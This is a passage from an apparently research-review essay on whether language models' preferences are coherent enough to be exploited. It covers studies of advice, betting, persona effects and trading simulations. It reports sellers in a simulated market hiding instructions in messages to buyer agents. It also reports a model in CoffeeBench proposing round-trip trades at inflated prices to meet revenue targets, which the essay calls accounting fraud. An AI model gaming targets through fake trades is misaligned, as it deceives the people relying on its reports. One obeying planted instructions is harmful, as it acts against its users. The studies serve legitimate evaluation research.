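This is weaker evidence of indifference than it seems. In three of the four groups of outcomes, both prizes were lives saved, differing only in species, nationality or religion. A conscientious surgeon can have a favourite patient and still operate equally well on a stranger. When Zhou and Ackerman tied winning to a harmful cause, the models' entries beat entries with no sponsor only 40.5% of the time, so consequences can affect the quality of the work. A commenter on *do llms have desires*, a forum post about the experiment, conceded that it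 is hard to put human lives at stake in an essay task and keep it realistic.

Preferences have a clearer effect on advice. In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) had five models rank 72 possible recipients of donations, then asked in separate sessions which of two recipients a user should support. The rank correlations between preference and advice were 0.94 to 0.98. The models also refused more often when the question involved recipients they ranked low. But when the models carried out complex tasks as agents, their performance was unrelated to which recipient would benefit.

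For exploitability, whether a model's preferences affect its advice matters more than whether they affect its effort, because a money pump only requires its victim to pay to swap one option for another, not to work harder for the one it prefers. Slama and colleagues also had each model divide $100,000 between 36 recipients, and its recommendations closely followed its preferences. A model with inconsistent preferences that gave this kind of advice about real money could lose a user's money, even if the loss didn't matter to the model.

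The user's position is still hard to predict from a model's answers to questions alone. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) fitted preferences to models' answers and used them to predict choices in the last round of several games, when there was nothing left to plan for. The predictions covered the model's own payoff, its partner's payoff, inequality and the environment. They differed from actual choices most consistently on the model's own payoff, which is what the fee in a money pump reduces.

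### Questions that allow no refusal

An agent offered a trade can keep what it has, but a forced choice usually has no such default. Suppose a model has a preference gap between every pair of A, B and C, and when forced to choose, it picks A over B, B over C and C over A. These answers form a cycle, but the model might refuse all three of the corresponding trades.

The effect of allowing neutral answers depends on where researchers allow them. Mahajan and colleagues compared models' rankings of abstract values with their choices in concrete scenarios. Allowing neutral answers about the abstract values made the rankings match the choices much better, because it removed weak preferences from the rankings. When the researchers also allowed neutral answers in the scenarios, many models gave them nearly every time, and the correlation between rankings and choices fell to around zero or below.

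Deployed agents often have to choose, such as when a customer needs a flight today, so a forced choice is realistic in those cases. The agent may book a worse flight because of how a website lists the options. But a money pump requires further trades that return the customer to the first flight with less money, and the agent can refuse those trades.

### Answers given in a role

Language models can take on characters with very different preferences. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) had two open-weight models choose between tasks, both as the default assistant and in other roles. The preferences of an "evil" role correlated at −0.15 with the assistant's. A test that uses a different prompt from the one used with customers could therefore measure the preferences of a different character.

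Gilg and colleagues also looked for a mechanism shared by the roles. They trained a simple formula to estimate the assistant's preferences from Gemma 3 27B's internal activity. The formula also predicted the evil role's preferences, but only weakly (correlation 0.24). When they strengthened the corresponding pattern of activity for one task and weakened it for the other, Gemma chose the first task about 99% of the time. Reversing the change reduced this to about 1%. The roles evidently share some of the mechanism, but the researchers found no clear sign of a separate set of preferences that stays the same in every role.

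If a model has no "real" preferences apart from the roles it plays, then testing the default assistant doesn't miss them, and the assistant is also what most customers use. Results are harder to interpret when an adversary changes the role between trades, as with the Qwen3 model that gambled when told to act angry and refused when told to act afraid. This resembles getting a customer drunk before reopening a negotiation, which can make money even if the customer's preferences are perfectly consistent within each state. Whether such a model counts as exploitable by the coherence argument's standard depends on whether the two roles are one agent, though its owner would lose money either way.

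### Objects that training may have ignored

The prediction is strongest for choices that optimisation has shaped. Developers train models to write working code and helpful answers, and probably give little thought to whether the models rank jokes transitively. Since training does not penalise a cycle among jokes, finding one is only weak evidence against the prediction, just as a consistent ranking of kayaks and horses is only weak evidence for it.

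Researchers can respond by testing choices closer to a model's work. GDPval is one attempt, but a model can do professional tasks well without choosing between them consistently. Forecasts, bets and diagnoses are better to test because the quality of these decisions depends on whether the model's beliefs, preferences and actions are consistent with each other.

### Whether answers predict actions

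*Alignment Revisited* (Gu, Wang and Han, 2025) borrows the distinction between stated and revealed preferences from economics. A language model's stated preferences are the principles it endorses in general, and its revealed preferences are its choices in detailed scenarios. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues object that these scenarios are hypothetical too, since a model told that it controls a runaway trolley does not actually control one. By that standard, most of the choices researchers have collected from language models are statements about what the model would do.

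Pal and colleagues compared models' stated beliefs with their bets. They asked models for the probability of events in 366 questions from Metaculus, a forecasting website. In a separate prompt, they gave the model $100 and a market probability, and told it to bet according to its own estimate. Suppose the model's probability for "yes", *p*, is higher than the market's, *q*. To maximise the expected logarithm of its money, the model should bet the fraction (*p* − *q*)/(1 − *q*) of it on "yes". If *p* is 0.554 and *q* is 0.454, the bet should be about $18.30.

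With this goal, most models' bets were further from the ideal amount than a bet of zero would have been. No model chose the side favoured by its stated belief in more than 79% of cases, and the GPT models often chose the other side in a majority of cases. GPT-4o and both Gemini models bet perfectly on a fair coin at unfair odds, so an inability to calculate bets doesn't fully explain these results.

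The wording of the prompt may explain some of this. The published example of a Metaculus prompt contains one worked bet, on "yes", while the coin prompt has one on each side. If the Metaculus example drew models towards "yes", they would bet against many of their beliefs, and the coin test wouldn't reveal it. Their bets would also agree across goals, and Pal and colleagues found that the direction of the bets correlated at 85% to 90% between two goals. The prompt also stated that no real money was involved.

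Betting against a belief also doesn't guarantee a loss. Suppose a model thinks an event is 60% likely but pays 55 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if the event doesn't happen. The ticket is worth 40 cents by the model's own estimate, but the model still profits if the event doesn't happen. To guarantee a profit, a trader would also have to sell the model a ticket on the event for 60 cents. A model that consistently bets one way might refuse that second ticket.

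*Do LLMs Act Like Rational Agents* used a different test for medical decisions. It obtained probabilities and diagnoses from four models in separate sessions, on four sets of patients. If a stated probability contains everything the model has worked out about the patient's illness, knowing the true diagnosis should not improve a prediction of the model's decision based on that probability. It did in all 16 combinations of model and dataset, so the decisions reflected information that the stated probabilities left out. Many of the improvements were small, though by one measure they ranged from less than 1% to 23%.

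*Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) compares the same four models' stated preferences with their decisions. A model could diagnose a disease, rule it out or defer the decision. The researchers asked each model how heavily it would penalize a missed disease, a false alarm and a deferral, then estimated the penalties that best explained its decisions. The table shows how often the stated and the estimated penalties, each combined with the model's stated probabilities, gave its actual decision.

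| Decisions explained | Costs the model reported | Costs fitted to its decisions | Fitted costs, with its probability in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 24.2% | 82.2% | 86.9% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 58.0% | 74.6% | 100.0% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 54.8% | 61.3% | 85.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 41.2% | 73.1% | 94.5% |

The fitted costs have an automatic advantage, because the researchers chose them to match the decisions. Some models also deferred almost every time in some settings, which a low cost of deferral easily explains. Still, a trader who relied on the reported costs would often be wrong about which offers a model would accept.

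Newer models' answers seem to predict their actions better. Smolin and Wilder asked nine models 16 questions about each of 500 cases in medicine, Werewolf and social science. They tested whether one hidden number, which they interpret as a degree of belief, could predict the answers. For the strongest models, this number ranked pairs of responses correctly about 80% to 95% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. For the best models, a single stated probability had more than 90% of the above-chance predictive power of all the other answers combined.

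They also described the same decision in three ways: act if the probability is above one-third, act if a miss costs twice as much as a false alarm, or take a bet at two-to-one odds. Weaker models often needed a higher degree of belief before acting when the decision was described as a bet. The strongest models showed little of this framing effect. Pal and colleagues tested models from 2025 or earlier, so their results may not apply to current models, though neither study repeated the other's test.

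However, a model can be predictable without being consistent. If it always waits for a 50% probability when the choice is described as a bet but acts at 33% under the other two descriptions, it is easy to predict, and a trader could exploit that. The main evidence of greater consistency is that the thresholds under the three descriptions move closer together.

### How trading agents lose money

In Project Vend, in 2025, Anthropic let a Claude model run a small shop in its office. Staff talked the model into giving discounts, and it sold some goods below cost. A persistent agent lost real money, but this doesn't show that it had cyclic preferences. The sales below cost may have come from bad bookkeeping. The discounts would show a framing effect only if the model would have rejected the same offers described differently.

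*Magentic Marketplace* (2025), Microsoft's simulated market, has agents buy from restaurants on behalf of customers. In some experiments, sellers use psychological persuasion, fake credentials or instructions hidden in their messages. A buyer with perfectly coherent preferences could still fall for a fake credential, because it gives them a false belief about the food. The experiments that vary the order of search results and offers are the most relevant to coherence, since a buyer who wants the same meal for the same price should not care which restaurant replied first.

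*CoffeeBench* (Sugiura, Hattori and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed simulation of long-term trading. Six agents run two coffee farms, two roasters and two shops for 90 simulated days. Each agent starts with $7,000 and is told to maximise its net income. The agents send each other messages, make offers and pay invoices. When an agent's history becomes too long, the agent continues from its own summary. Eight models took turns running one roaster, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 ran the other five firms.

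| Model running the roaster | Average net income | Gross margin |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | $15,925 | 52% |
| GPT-6 Astra | $14,369 | 40% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $5,577 | 24% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | −$210 | 8% |
| Simple rule-based program | $3,163 | 34% |

The large differences come mainly from prices. The leaders sold for more, and Sonnet also bought its beans for much less. A roaster that charges $11 when the customer would have paid $20 gives up $9, but its preferences may still be consistent. The other firms also had private information, such as their own costs, so a roaster could have made a bad deal because it lacked that information.

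One of the experiments produced trades that look like a money pump. Sugiura and colleagues gave both roasters a revenue target, and GPT-6 Astra then proposed that the two firms sell goods back and forth at inflated prices. Some rival models accepted, though Claude Sonnet 5.5 always refused. The goods ended up where they started, but both firms recorded more revenue, which counted toward their targets. Like the daily commuter, they were paying for something other than where they ended up. An observer who assumed that they cared only about profit would wrongly conclude that their preferences were incoherent, when they were committing accounting fraud to meet their targets.

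The simulation could still help to find real money pumps, because the researchers published complete records of the agents' actions. Someone could search the records for cases in which a firm sold a batch of coffee and bought it back for more, even though no change in its stock, its orders or the market explained the repurchase. They would need to check whether the firm had been persuaded or given false information, but such a case would be much closer to the predicted loss than a low profit is.

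### Whether consistency shows that a model has goals

Passing a consistency test is weak evidence of goal-directedness, because very simple policies can pass. Splitting every budget evenly satisfies GARP, and a doctor who always defers is consistent with some cost function. *Do LLMs Act Like Rational Agents* describes an even simpler case, in which an agent that states random probabilities and makes random decisions passes the test that uses the true diagnoses, because its decisions contain no information about the patients.

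A better test is whether the supposed goal predicts how a model's decisions change when it is given new costs. If the decisions come from separate beliefs and costs, a researcher should be able to calculate the change in advance. Yamin and colleagues did this for their diagnostic models. The calculated benefit of new costs correlated at 0.56 with the actual benefit. The correlation rose to 0.91 when they used the costs that the models seemed to have adopted, but they had to see the new decisions to estimate those costs.

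Changing the models' beliefs worked much less well. When the researchers supplied accurate probabilities, the correlation between calculated and actual benefits was −0.26. The models also began to act as if deferring carried a larger penalty, so the new information had changed their apparent preferences as well as their beliefs. They were therefore goal-directed in a limited sense, because their decisions responded sensibly to a stated objective, but the objective they acted on wasn't stable when the prompt changed.

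Failing a consistency test is equally weak evidence that a system has no goals. Companies pursue profit even when their boards' votes form cycles, and a person who can be talked into a bad trade may still spend years working towards a degree. In the coffee simulation, Claude Sonnet 5.5 earned more than twice its starting cash by planning purchases, negotiating and setting prices over 90 days. This behaviour was goal-directed by any practical standard, although the goal came from its instructions. Any cyclic preferences it had between hotels would not have reduced its profit, because none of the other firms sold hotel rooms.
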